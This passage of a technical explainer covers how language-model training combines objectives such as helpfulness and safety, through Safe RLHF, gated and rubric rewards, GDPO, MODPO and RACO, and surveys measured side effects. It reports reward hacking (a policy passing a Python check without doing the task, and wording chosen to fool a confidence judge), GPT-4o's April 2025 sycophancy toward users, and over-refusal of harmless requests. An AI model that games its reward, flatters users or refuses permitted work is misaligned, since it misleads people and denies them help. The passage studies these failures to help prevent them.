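Here α is a learning rate and J is a running average of how far the cost is above the limit. With α = 0.1 and λ = 1, a policy 0.5 over the limit raises λ to 1.05, and one 0.5 under it lowers λ to 0.95. The program also divides the objective by 1 + λ, which gives helpfulness a weight of 1/(1 + λ). In the sleeping-pill example, with cost as the negative of the safety score, A therefore scores higher while λ is below two-thirds. The developer sets the acceptable level of harm, and training determines the weight.

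The limit applies to the average cost, so a policy can meet it and still produce some responses with a high cost. If 99 responses have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods that tighten the condition. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the policy is within the limit, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

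In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call Safe RLHF more complex and less stable than the standard pipeline because it must fit an extra model and tune λ while the policy changes. They trained Mistral-7B in several ways on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Share of responses that were harmless |
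|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| PPO for helpfulness | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| PPO for safety | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

The rows for single-objective PPO show how strongly the objectives conflict on this data. GAPO, proposed by Li and colleagues, calculates a separate gradient for each objective, rescales the gradients to equal length and looks for an update that improves both objectives. It beat Safe RLHF on both scores, but the comparison is not quite fair, because Safe RLHF only has to keep the cost within a limit, not make the policy as safe as possible. If the harmlessness score is the cost with its sign reversed, the SFT model already met a limit of zero, and Safe RLHF followed its formula by raising helpfulness and leaving harmlessness where it was. A stricter limit might have given a different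 balance.

With a gate, a response has to pass every criterion:

R = 1 if all criteria pass, and 0 otherwise

Reflection AI used gates to train Beam to follow instructions. For simple constraints, such as a word limit, a response had to pass a Python check, and a judge had to confirm that it addressed the request. With the Python check alone, the model learned to meet the constraint without doing the task. For prompts with about 22 criteria each, the company found that an all-or-nothing reward produced more responses that met every criterion than rewarding the average across criteria or mixing the two methods did.

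Gates work only if the policy sometimes passes them. If each of 22 criteria passes independently 90% of the time, about 10% of responses pass them all, and 81% of groups of 16 responses contain at least one that does. At 80% per criterion, only 11% of groups do. In groups where no response passes, every response scores zero, so they provide no training signal for GRPO.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, got the opposite result to Reflection AI's. They trained three models to write open-ended responses, which a judge scored against a list of criteria. They compared several ways of combining the scores. The veto method lets hard rules override the other criteria, and the minimum method gives the most weight to the lowest score. The table shows averages over six benchmarks of chat, writing, emotional understanding, science and health.

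| Way of combining the criteria | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.8 | 50.0 | 54.4 |
| Veto | 40.2 | 53.7 | 61.4 |
| Minimum | 40.6 | 54.0 | 61.3 |
| Sum with equal weights | 43.5 | 58.0 | 65.5 |
| Sum with weights chosen by GPT-4o | 43.3 | 58.6 | 66.4 |
| Focal Reward, better version | 45.7 | 60.0 | 68.9 |

The two results probably differ because the tasks do. Beam's prompts listed explicit requirements, and a response succeeded only if it met them all. An essay can be weak in one respect and still be good, so a reward that ignores its other merits discards information.

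Focal Reward, in the last row, changes the weights during training. It estimates how well the best current responses satisfy each criterion, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies the criterion's weight by roughly the square of the gap between that estimate and 1. A criterion at 0.9 keeps about 1% of its weight and one at 0.5 keeps 25%, before a final step restores the original total weight. For each model, this method scored higher on all six benchmarks than the fixed weights with the best average score, but it gives the developer less control. If a developer gives safety twice the weight of style, style may still count for more during training because the policy is already safe on most prompts.

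### Objectives written in words

All of these formulas need scores, which a developer can get from written instructions instead of thousands of human comparisons. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, did this with a short list of principles. In the first stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to a principle, then learned from the rewritten versions. In the second, a model chose the better of two responses according to a principle. Anthropic trained a reward model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then applied reinforcement learning as usual.

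The principles are easy to read and change, but they affect the policy indirectly. Mu and colleagues object that a guideline such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the meaning of "harmful" up to the labelling model. The reward model may also learn the written policy badly from the labels. When Mu and colleagues gave experienced human annotators detailed instructions, trained a reward model and ran PPO, the resulting model refused every harmless prompt in their test. The instructions were right about refusals but didn't specify how often to include a bad one, and only a third of the training examples for harmless prompts included a refusal with a low rating. As a result, the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as good answers. Safety data made up only 1% of its training set.

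OpenAI's rule-based rewards skip the step in which a reward model learns the rules. The grader's probabilities that its yes-or-no statements are true go straight into the reward as the features φ₁, φ₂ and so on, about 20 for each type of response:

R = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

The developer doesn't have to guess the weights. A model writes four responses to each of 6,700 prompts to order: for a dangerous request, a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a response with the forbidden content. The written policy fixes their ranking. The program then adjusts the weights to minimise

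max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better))

over all the ranked pairs, which is zero once each better response leads by at least one point. With so few weights, this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. The researchers could also check the rankings on unused examples before they started any reinforcement learning. The human labour came to 518 labelled responses, which they used to improve the grader's prompts.

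Mu and colleagues compared three large models trained with PPO. The researchers themselves judged the responses without knowing which model had written them.

| Training signal | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless prompts not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Helpfulness and human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Helpfulness and rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

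F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it weights needless refusals and unsafe answers equally. A developer more worried about unsafe answers might prefer the model trained with human labels. The lead of rule-based rewards over helpfulness alone is also small, at 1.3 points with a standard error of 0.7 to 0.8 on each figure. An automated test on a larger set of prompts gave a similar order at the top, with 94.4 for rule-based rewards and 92.1 for helpfulness alone, although its grader used the same statements as the reward. The rules clearly removed most of the over-refusal that came with human labels, but they led to a few unsafe responses.

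The method depends on a good grader. The smallest grader tested classified 44% of statements correctly, and the largest classified 94% correctly. Models trained with weaker graders refused more harmless requests.

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, teaches a reasoning model the text of the policy itself. A model first answers prompts that include the relevant safety rules and writes out how they apply. The developer then removes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided. Next, the developer applies reinforcement learning, using a judge model with access to the rules. The trained model can then apply a rule to a case that no statement or label covered, if it recalls the rule correctly.

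During 2025 and 2026, developers extended written criteria from safety to general quality, with a separate rubric for each prompt. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, had GPT-5 write the rubrics before training began. Another model turned exact requirements, such as length limits, into small programs. During training, a judge marks each criterion as met, partly met or missed, for 1, 0.5 or 0 points, and also gives the whole response a general score. When the prompt has exact requirements, the reward is

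R = (rubric score + share of checks passed + α · general score) / (2 + α)

For example, suppose an answer about two painkillers meets a criterion with weight 3, partly meets one with weight 2 and misses one with weight 1, so its rubric score is 4/6, or 0.67. If it passes its length check and the judge gives it 0.8 overall, the reward with α = 1 is 0.82. Failing the length check would lower the reward to 0.49, a drop of a third of the maximum reward, whereas a gate would reduce it to zero.

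Weng and colleagues trained four models with this reward and raised their average scores on five benchmarks by 4.7 to 8.7 points. These gains are relative to each model before training, so they don't by themselves show how much the rubrics added beyond what a plain judge would have achieved. The team also lowered α steadily during each run, which shifted the balance between the rubric and the general score.

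A rubric can reward the wrong behaviour. Reflection AI wanted Beam to answer factual questions only when it was likely to be right, and first used five levels of reward that depended on how confident an answer sounded. The policy learned to choose wording that fooled the judge. The company then switched to a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected reward for answering is p, so answering is better than declining only when p is above 0.5. The reward for declining is a clear control, and a developer who wanted a more cautious model could raise it to 0.7.

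Editing any of these texts is quick, but the edit does not affect the deployed model until the developer repeats part of the training.

| Method | Work to repeat after changing the text |
|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Model-written revisions and labels, SFT, the reward model, reinforcement learning |
| Rule-based rewards | Example responses and their ranking, the weights, reinforcement learning; SFT if the ideal response has changed |
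| Deliberative alignment | Reasoning examples, SFT, reinforcement learning with the new text for the judge |
| Rubric rewards | Rubrics for the affected prompts, reinforcement learning |

Suppose a developer whose model refuses too many medical questions changes the rule for questions about ordinary doses from "refuse" to "answer". With rule-based rewards, every refusal of such a question earns less reward from the first training step. With Constitutional AI, the change affects the model only through new labels and a new reward model, and either may reflect it imprecisely. With both methods, the model's behavior may also change in ways the written rules don't mention.

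### How GRPO can hide the number of objectives met

GRPO was designed for a single reward, and adding several rewards together before it normalises them can discard information. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, show this with two responses and two objectives, each worth 0 or 1. In one group, the first response meets neither objective and the second meets one, so the totals are (0, 1). In another group, the second response meets both, and the totals are (0, 2). GRPO's normalisation gives both groups the same advantages:

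(0, 1) → (−0.71, 0.71)

(0, 2) → (−0.71, 0.71)

The policy gets exactly the same update in both cases, although the second response achieved twice as much in the second group. Dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels this difference, just as it cancels any change in the scale of the whole reward.

NVIDIA's alternative, group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization (GDPO), normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

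advantage = w₁ · normalised r₁ + w₂ · normalised r₂ + …

In the first group, only one objective separates the responses, and the advantages are still ±0.71. In the second group, both objectives do, and the advantages are ±1.41. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that adding objectives does not enlarge the updates.

GDPO does not always provide a training signal where GRPO fails to. If three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one objective and (0, 0, 1) on the other, all the totals are 1 and GRPO gives no signal. Liu and colleagues present this as a case where GDPO separates the responses, but with equal weights the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel, so GDPO gives no signal either.

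In their first experiment, the researchers trained models to call software tools, with a reward from −3 to 3 for correct calls and a reward of 0 or 1 for the right format. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With a model twice the size, the gains were 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as some versions of GRPO do, produced no correctly formatted output. GDPO also puts the two rewards on the same scale, which gives format more influence than it has in a plain sum. Part of the improvement may come from that change in weight rather than from the finer signal.

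The paper's more useful finding for a developer is that lowering a reward's weight can have little effect on the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within the limit. The length reward was much easier to earn, and both algorithms maximised it early, which hurt correctness. Lowering its weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model ran over the limit, and a clear effect appeared only at 0.25.

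Normalisation may explain this for GDPO. Once all but one response in a group of 16 are short enough, the long one has a normalised length score of −3.75. If half the group is correct, a correct answer has a normalised score of only about 0.97. With a length weight of 0.5, the long response loses 1.9, about twice what a correct answer gains. With a weight of 0.25, it loses 0.94, which roughly cancels that gain.

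Gating one of the two rewards worked better. A response then earned the length reward only if it was also correct. The table gives results on AIME, a set of competition problems.

| Training | Correct answers | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, independent length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, independent length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
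| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the gate in place, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 made long responses steadily more common, as a developer would expect. Separate weights therefore don't guarantee control. A developer with an easy objective and a hard one should try several weights on a small model, and consider making the easy reward depend on the hard one.

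Other teams have since adopted GDPO. *APE* (2026) uses it to train models that rewrite prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it for a model that searches for information. Both cite GRPO's loss of detail as their reason.

### Several objectives without reinforcement learning

DPO can also handle several objectives if the data have a separate label for each. The simplest way is to calculate one DPO loss per objective and minimise their weighted sum. The developer can then change the weights and train again on the same pairs.

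Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, proposed a closer equivalent of the weighted reward, called multi-objective DPO (MODPO). It uses preference pairs for one objective and reward models for the others. The derivation follows that of DPO, with the weighted sum of rewards in place of the single reward, and log Z(x) cancels as before. With pairs for helpfulness, a safety reward model s and weight w on helpfulness, the loss for one pair is

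−log σ((β · [d(chosen) − d(rejected)] − (1 − w) · [s(chosen) − s(rejected)]) / w)

where d is the log ratio from the DPO loss. In the sleeping-pill example, A is the chosen response because it is more helpful, and its safety score is 1.5 lower than B's. If A's true lead in helpfulness is one point, then over many labels the expression inside σ settles at 1. At w = 0.8, this makes β times the gap in log ratios equal to 0.5, and the policy leans towards A. At w = 0.5, it comes to −0.25, and the policy leans towards B. These are the differences between the two weighted totals at the start of this section. The label still says that A is more helpful, but the safety term outweighs it.

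MODPO therefore lets the developer adjust the weight that is implicit in an ordinary DPO label. It requires at least one reward model, but the developer can train it once or download one, and it only has to score stored responses. Each choice of w needs its own training run. Zhou and colleagues report that MODPO matched or beat reinforcement learning with weighted rewards on safety and long-form question answering, using about a third of the compute. The developer whose model refuses too many medical questions could replace the safety model with a grader for over-refusal and try several weights on the same preference pairs.

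Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, again remove the reward model. Their method, RACO, starts from one DPO loss per objective. When two objectives conflict, a step that lowers the weighted sum of the losses can make one of them worse, and RACO addresses this problem. In a set of 92,858 pairs of summaries, they found that the label for the better summary and the label for the shorter one disagreed on 60% of pairs.

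At each training step, RACO calculates a gradient for each objective and the weighted average of those gradients. It then looks for a nearby direction that does more for the objective that would gain least, and adds a correction in that direction. A setting, c, controls the size of the correction. In early trials the correction often favoured the objective the developer cared about less, so the researchers capped each objective's share of the correction at its weight. For example, with weights of 0.8 for quality and 0.2 for brevity, a 0.7 share for brevity would be cut to 0.2.

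On summaries, RACO usually improved both objectives, while the plain weighted loss tended to improve the one with the larger weight and harm the other. The results on safety were less even. For Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a GPT-5.1 judge told to put harmlessness first preferred RACO's responses to those of two simpler methods in 51% to 79% of comparisons, depending on the weights and the method. For Gemma3-4B-Instruct, the range was 46% to 64%. Chen and colleagues also prove that RACO converges, but to a critical point of the same weighted loss. This doesn't guarantee a better final balance than the plain weighted loss, so the case for RACO rests on the experiments, which used models of at most 8 billion parameters.

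RACO uses no reward models or sampling, but it needs a separate gradient for each objective at every step, which takes more memory. Li and colleagues dealt with the same problem in GAPO by using only the last layer's gradients. RACO's best value of c also varied across models, from 0.4 to 0.8.

Direct methods can also include a limit on an objective. SafeDPO turns the constrained objective of *Safe RLHF* into supervised learning on stored responses. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* uses only preference pairs to maximise one objective while holding the others above thresholds that the developer sets. Both methods, like MODPO and RACO, use only the responses in the dataset, so they deal as poorly as offline DPO with faults that first appear during training.

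## Can one behaviour be changed without moving the others?

Because all behaviours share the same parameters, a developer who raises only the weight on over-refusal may still change other behaviours.

A little calculus shows why. Let a be the gradient of the target behaviour, which is the direction in parameter space that increases it fastest, and let b be the gradient of some other behaviour. A small step of size η along a changes them by about

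target behaviour: η · (a · a)

other behaviour: η · (a · b)

The second change is zero only if the gradients are at right angles. In a toy network with two parameters, suppose the target behaviour has gradient a = (3, 1) and the other behaviour has gradient b = (1, −1). Then a · a = 10 and a · b = 2, so the other behaviour moves a fifth as far as the target. A real network has billions of parameters, which leaves room for many directions that are nearly at right angles, but the usual training objectives don't push the gradients towards them.

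### A test of independence

To test whether a change is independent, a developer can train the current recipe several times with different random seeds, change one term, and train the same number of times again. They then measure every behaviour they care about in all the models. If a score has standard deviation s between identical runs, the difference between two averages of n runs has standard deviation

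s · √(2/n)

Suppose refusals of dangerous requests vary by 1.5 points between runs. With three runs on each side, the formula gives 1.2 points, so a fall of one point could easily be noise, while a fall of five almost certainly isn't. Checking 40 behaviours at the usual 5% threshold would also produce about two false alarms on average.

Based on the GPU time He and colleagues measured, the six runs would take 112 GPU-hours with DPO and 121 with GRPO for a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Resampling the test questions takes less compute, but the resulting intervals leave out the variation between training runs. Reflection AI acknowledges this limitation in its comparison of versions of Beam, which resampled the evaluation tasks 10,000 times.

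*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) shows how repeated runs help separate real side effects from noise. It compares two versions of a model, one with web text and one with safety text in the last part of pretraining. After DPO on general chat preferences from Chatbot Arena, refusals of a set of unsafe prompts fell by 15.5 points in the web version and 11.7 in the safety version. The standard deviations over three seeds were 0.6 and 0.8, so both the side effect and the difference between the versions are much larger than the variation between seeds. In a related run, over-refusal rose by 50.4 points in one version and 51.4 in the other, but the standard deviations were 1.3 and 1.6, so that difference is within the noise.

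### How large are side effects?

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) report the broadest measurements in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*. They chose 24 traits, such as cooperation, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests, and increased one at a time in three models of up to 120 billion parameters. They used SFT on 50 examples, GRPO with a judge's score as the reward, or prompts alone, then scored each changed model on all 24 traits. Over 237 runs, the other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the target trait. This ratio was similar for every method, but SFT and GRPO tended to move different traits, with a correlation of only 0.42 between their side effects.

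Some side effects would surprise a developer. For example, SFT on cooperative answers made all three models more willing to comply with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations of the judge's rescaled scores. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the overall ratio is more reliable than the result for any single pair of traits.

They also trained copies on neutral examples that targeted no trait, and these copies changed too. Qwen3.5-9B, for instance, became slightly less likely to refuse harmful requests and showed less care for the user. Across all the SFT runs on this model, the average side effect pointed strongly towards its pretraining-only version, which suggests that almost any further training undoes some of the earlier post-training. A developer who patches a finished model should therefore compare the patched model with a copy given the same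 amount of neutral training.

Side effects are hard to predict. Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of about 0.35 with the measured effects of SFT. Asking for the trait in a system prompt and seeing what else changed predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.58. This method needs no training, so a developer could use it as a first check.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a side effect that reached the public. OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with SFT and then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, whose relative weights affect the model's behaviour. The April update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, as well as changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the combined model flattered users,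 validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably made the problem worse. Two changes can be harmless separately but harmful together. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.3 below a frank one, and each of two new signals scores it 0.2 above the frank one. The frank answer still leads by 0.1 if either new signal is added alone, but the flattering answer leads by 0.1 if both are added. Training then makes flattery more common, even though the primary signal's weight is unchanged.

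OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no weights and no results from retraining without the ratings signal, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

Before the launch, the usual evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead, starting the rollout on 24 April and finishing it the next day. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

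A test of independence would have caught this only if it had measured sycophancy and covered the combined update. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight recipes, or 24 runs with three seeds each, which is unrealistic for a large model. Comparing only the old recipe with the final combination is feasible, but it can't show which change caused a problem. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its deployment process and decided that problems with a model's personality can block a launch.

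### A reward for one personality

Limiting a reward to certain prompts doesn't necessarily limit its effect to them. OpenAI trained ChatGPT's former "Nerdy" personality with a reward for playful language that applied only when the personality's system prompt was present. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's odd habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to this reward. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

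The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. As these mentions increased during training with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI had also reused model-written answers as SFT data, which could reinforce the habit in later models. To fix this, the company retired the personality, removed the reward that had encouraged the habit and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI's coding product needed an extra instruction not to mention goblins.

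### Needless questions in Beam

Reflection AI had a similar problem with a more ordinary habit. Part of Beam's training used customer-service and personal-assistant tasks in which a simulated user sometimes left out necessary information at the start. Some tasks required the model to ask for it. After this training, the model also asked needless questions in ordinary conversation. It hadn't learned to ask only when information was missing.

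The engineers kept the collaborative tasks and changed the reward for ordinary conversation. They multiplied it by penalties from the two graders, one for unnecessary content and one for withheld content. Without the second grader, a policy that loses reward for adding a question to its answer could avoid the penalty by asking the question and leaving out the answer.

Reflection AI says that the penalties reduced the needless questions but doesn't give rates. It also doesn't report whether Beam still asks as many useful questions in the collaborative tasks, so the penalties may have reduced those too.

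The company gives figures for safety training. The reward favoured both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but there were five harmful requests for each harmless one. During reinforcement learning, the rate of refusing harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, and the rate of answering harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage, which combined this model with a specialist in coding and reasoning, partly reversed both changes. Compared with the model after SFT, the combined model refused about 3.5% more harmful requests and answered 1.6% fewer harmless ones. A developer who measures side effects halfway through a pipeline may therefore fix something that a later stage would have corrected.

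Side effects also depend on model size. Scaling an early version of this model from 100 to 501 billion parameters, with the same data and training recipe, cut over-refusal by 48.7%, while its pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Side effects measured on a small model may therefore overstate those on a large one.

### Which habits will reinforcement learning amplify?

Reflection AI also developed a way to forecast such changes from the SFT model. Let p be the fraction of responses that show a behaviour, and let g be the difference in reward between responses with and without it, in standard deviations within a GRPO group. Responses with the behaviour then have an average advantage of (1 − p)g, and those without it have −pg. The forecast assumes that each batch changes the log-weight of a kind of response in proportion to its frequency times its average advantage. With a constant c for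 the learning rate and the rest of the recipe, the changes are

with the behaviour: c · p · (1 − p)g

without the behaviour: −c · (1 − p) · pg

Subtracting the second from the first gives the change in the behaviour's log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)):

change per batch ≈ 2c · g · p(1 − p)

The behaviour becomes more common if g is positive, dies out if g is negative, and stays at its SFT level if g is near zero. The speed of the change depends on the starting frequency, p. A behaviour in half of all responses has p(1 − p) = 0.25, and one in 2% of responses has about 0.02, so the rarer behaviour's log-odds change about thirteen times more slowly at first. Very common behaviours are also slow to change. If the model refuses a certain kind of medical question 98% of the time, a new reward meant to correct this will have little effect for a while.

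The engineers measured p and g before reinforcement learning began, using a few dozen groups of scored responses, and fitted c once on a completed run. They tested a related equation, in which the reward rises in proportion to the spread of scores within a group. Over 318 runs, its forecasts of the gain in each part of the reward correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler predictor based on the best of several attempts by the starting model.

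Those correlations are for rewards, not behaviours. Reflection AI reports that the equation also correctly predicted whether a behavioural fault would grow or shrink under different reward functions. Reflection AI used these predictions to choose filters and reward changes that reduced unnecessary markdown and formulaic answers.

A developer worried about medical refusals could sample answers to harmless questions, count the refusals and compare their rewards with those of other answers. If the refusals score higher, the reward needs correcting before training starts. But the measurement should cover the whole mix of tasks. In Beam's case, needless questions might have earned no reward in ordinary conversation and still have spread because the collaborative tasks rewarded asking questions.

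### Interference inside the reward model

If one reward model scores both helpfulness and safety, the two can interfere before the model is used to train the policy. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF, a third on the helpfulness comparisons, a third on the harmlessness comparisons and a third on both. The table shows how often each kind scored the better response higher in three tests.

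| Better response | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a dangerous request | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Refusing an offensive request | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| Answering a harmless request that looks unsafe | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

Training on both sets gave a compromise that worked poorly for dangerous requests. The resulting reward model would reward a policy for answering more than half of them.

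Tanwar and Atanasova also took the cases that at least one specialised model judged correctly and calculated the share that the mixed model also got right. This share, called retention, averaged 57% on helpfulness tests and 62% on harmlessness tests. These figures exaggerate the loss, because three models guessing at random between two responses would have a retention of 50%.

The evidence from inside the networks is more informative. About half of the neurons most active for helpfulness or harmlessness were important for both. Switching off these shared neurons in the mixed model lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 on helpfulness tests, while switching off neurons specific to one objective lowered it by about a point or less. The researchers then replaced the shared neurons' activity with activity from either the helpful model or the harmless model. The two replacements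 usually moved the mixed model's accuracy in opposite directions on harmlessness tests, but showed almost no pattern on helpfulness tests.

Separate reward models for helpfulness and safety avoid this interference in the scores. But the study trained no policies, and even a policy trained on scores without interference has to store both behaviours in one network.

### Training for one preference after another

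DPO has no separate scorer, so interference shows up directly in the policy. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this interference on a Llama 3 model in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*. In the table, "in turn" means training on one preference and then the other. For the last two rows, the researchers sampled 64 responses per prompt and made pairs from the best and worst.

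| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO for safety | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| DPO for helpfulness | 30.0% | 68.3% |
| DPO for both, in turn | 97.5% | 46.4% |
| DPO for both, together | 99.4% | 54.3% |

Safety training raised the score on its target by 44 points but lowered helpfulness by 14. Helpfulness training raised helpfulness by 18 points but lowered harmlessness by 17. Training on both at once worked better than training on one after the other.

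Huang, Lin and colleagues blame the prompts. On purely dangerous requests, more than 30% of the model's responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and drawing 64 samples instead of 16 didn't help. The resulting pairs could teach the model to refuse, but little about how to be safe and useful at once. Their method, multi-objective reward assimilation (MORA), has a language model combine each such prompt with a request of another kind. For example, a question about poisoning someone might be extended to ask how doctors treat accidental poisoning, so the best response declines the first part and answers the second. The policy then writes several responses to each new prompt. MORA keeps the prompts for which some responses meet the other objectives and some don't, pairs the best response that meets them with the worst that doesn't, and trains the policy on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

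In a test that added truthfulness as a third preference, the researchers trained a Llama 3 model on the three preferences in turn. With ordinary DPO data, 52.7% of responses were harmless and the helpfulness win rate was 70.9%. With MORA's data, the figures were 99.7% and 76.6%, and truthfulness improved too. Better data can therefore reduce a side effect without any change to the loss. However, MORA's effect on over-refusal remains unclear, because the harmlessness test contained only harmful requests and a model that also refused anything suspicious would have passed it.

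### The same repair with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

To reduce needless medical refusals, a developer using SFT adds examples of good answers. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) shows that the result depends heavily on the mix of answers and refusals. All five models refused at least 80% of harmless prompts within 30 steps of training on refusals alone. The best mixtures still led models to refuse 14% to 23% of harmless prompts, while refusing 90% to 93% of harmful ones. The best proportion also differed between models, so a developer can't rely on one from another project.

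The content of the added examples can matter more than their number. Xue and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed, then restored refusals using either SFT or PPO with a rule-based reward. For the harmless examples, they used either a general instruction dataset of about 22,000 examples or 248 harmless rewrites of the harmful requests. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. The first three result columns show refusals of harmless prompts, and the last shows harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

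| Training | Maths problems | Database questions | Harmless prompts that look unsafe | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 84.6% |
| SFT, general examples | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 0% |
| PPO, general examples | 0% | 2.1% | 98.5% | 0.3% |
| SFT, rewritten requests | 1.0% | 5.4% | 59.2% | 2.1% |
| PPO, rewritten requests | 0% | 1.3% | 57.1% | 9.7% |

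With general examples, SFT made the model refuse nearly all school maths problems, and PPO did not. But PPO did little to prevent refusals of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, which are the ones a medical developer cares about. The rewritten requests reduced these refusals with both methods, but also led to more unsafe answers. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by keywords and reported a single figure for each setting, so small differences in the table may be noise.

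Developers can also repair SFT data by removing examples. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. They traced this to about 250 training examples that correctly rejected false claims about inventors, all in the same question format. Removing some of these examples or adding true claims with correct answers reduced the fault, and the retrained models still rejected over 90% of false claims. The repair therefore came close to changing one behaviour independently, at least for the two behaviours measured. Later DPO and reinforcement learning can't be relied on to remove such faults, because another habit from Tülu 3's SFT data, pretending to run software on maths problems, survived both.

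With DPO, the developer relabels pairs or collects new ones that prefer an answer to a needless refusal. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that in Hausa, DPO after SFT lowered the rate of false refusals to 11% while the model still refused every harmful prompt. But 94% to 95% of its refusals were in poor Hausa, whereas 32% to 45% had been of high or medium quality after SFT alone. The pairs had taught the model when to refuse, but nothing in the loss rewarded fluent wording.

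A DPO repair can also fail even when its training metrics look good. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three attempts to teach a small Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. In one attempt, the model distinguished almost perfectly between the chosen and rejected responses in training, but it refused none of 16 new harmful requests when it wrote its own answers.

With reinforcement learning, the developer changes a reward weight or a grader and repeats the run, as Reflection AI did for needless questions. The policy's own responses then show whether the change is working. The other reward terms can counter some side effects as they appear, but not those that no term measures, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. There is some evidence that reinforcement learning disturbs unrelated skills less than SFT does. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that, for the same gain on a target task, SFT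 reduced performance on other tasks significantly more. Hunter and colleagues, however, tested traits such as cooperation rather than skills, and found side effects of similar relative size with GRPO and SFT.

No published study appears to compare the side effects of all three repairs directly. Hunter and colleagues come closest for SFT and reinforcement learning, but they didn't test DPO. A fair comparison would use each method to reduce refusals of the same medical questions by the same amount, repeat every run with several seeds, and then measure the models' other behaviours.

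## Can objectives be trained separately and then combined?

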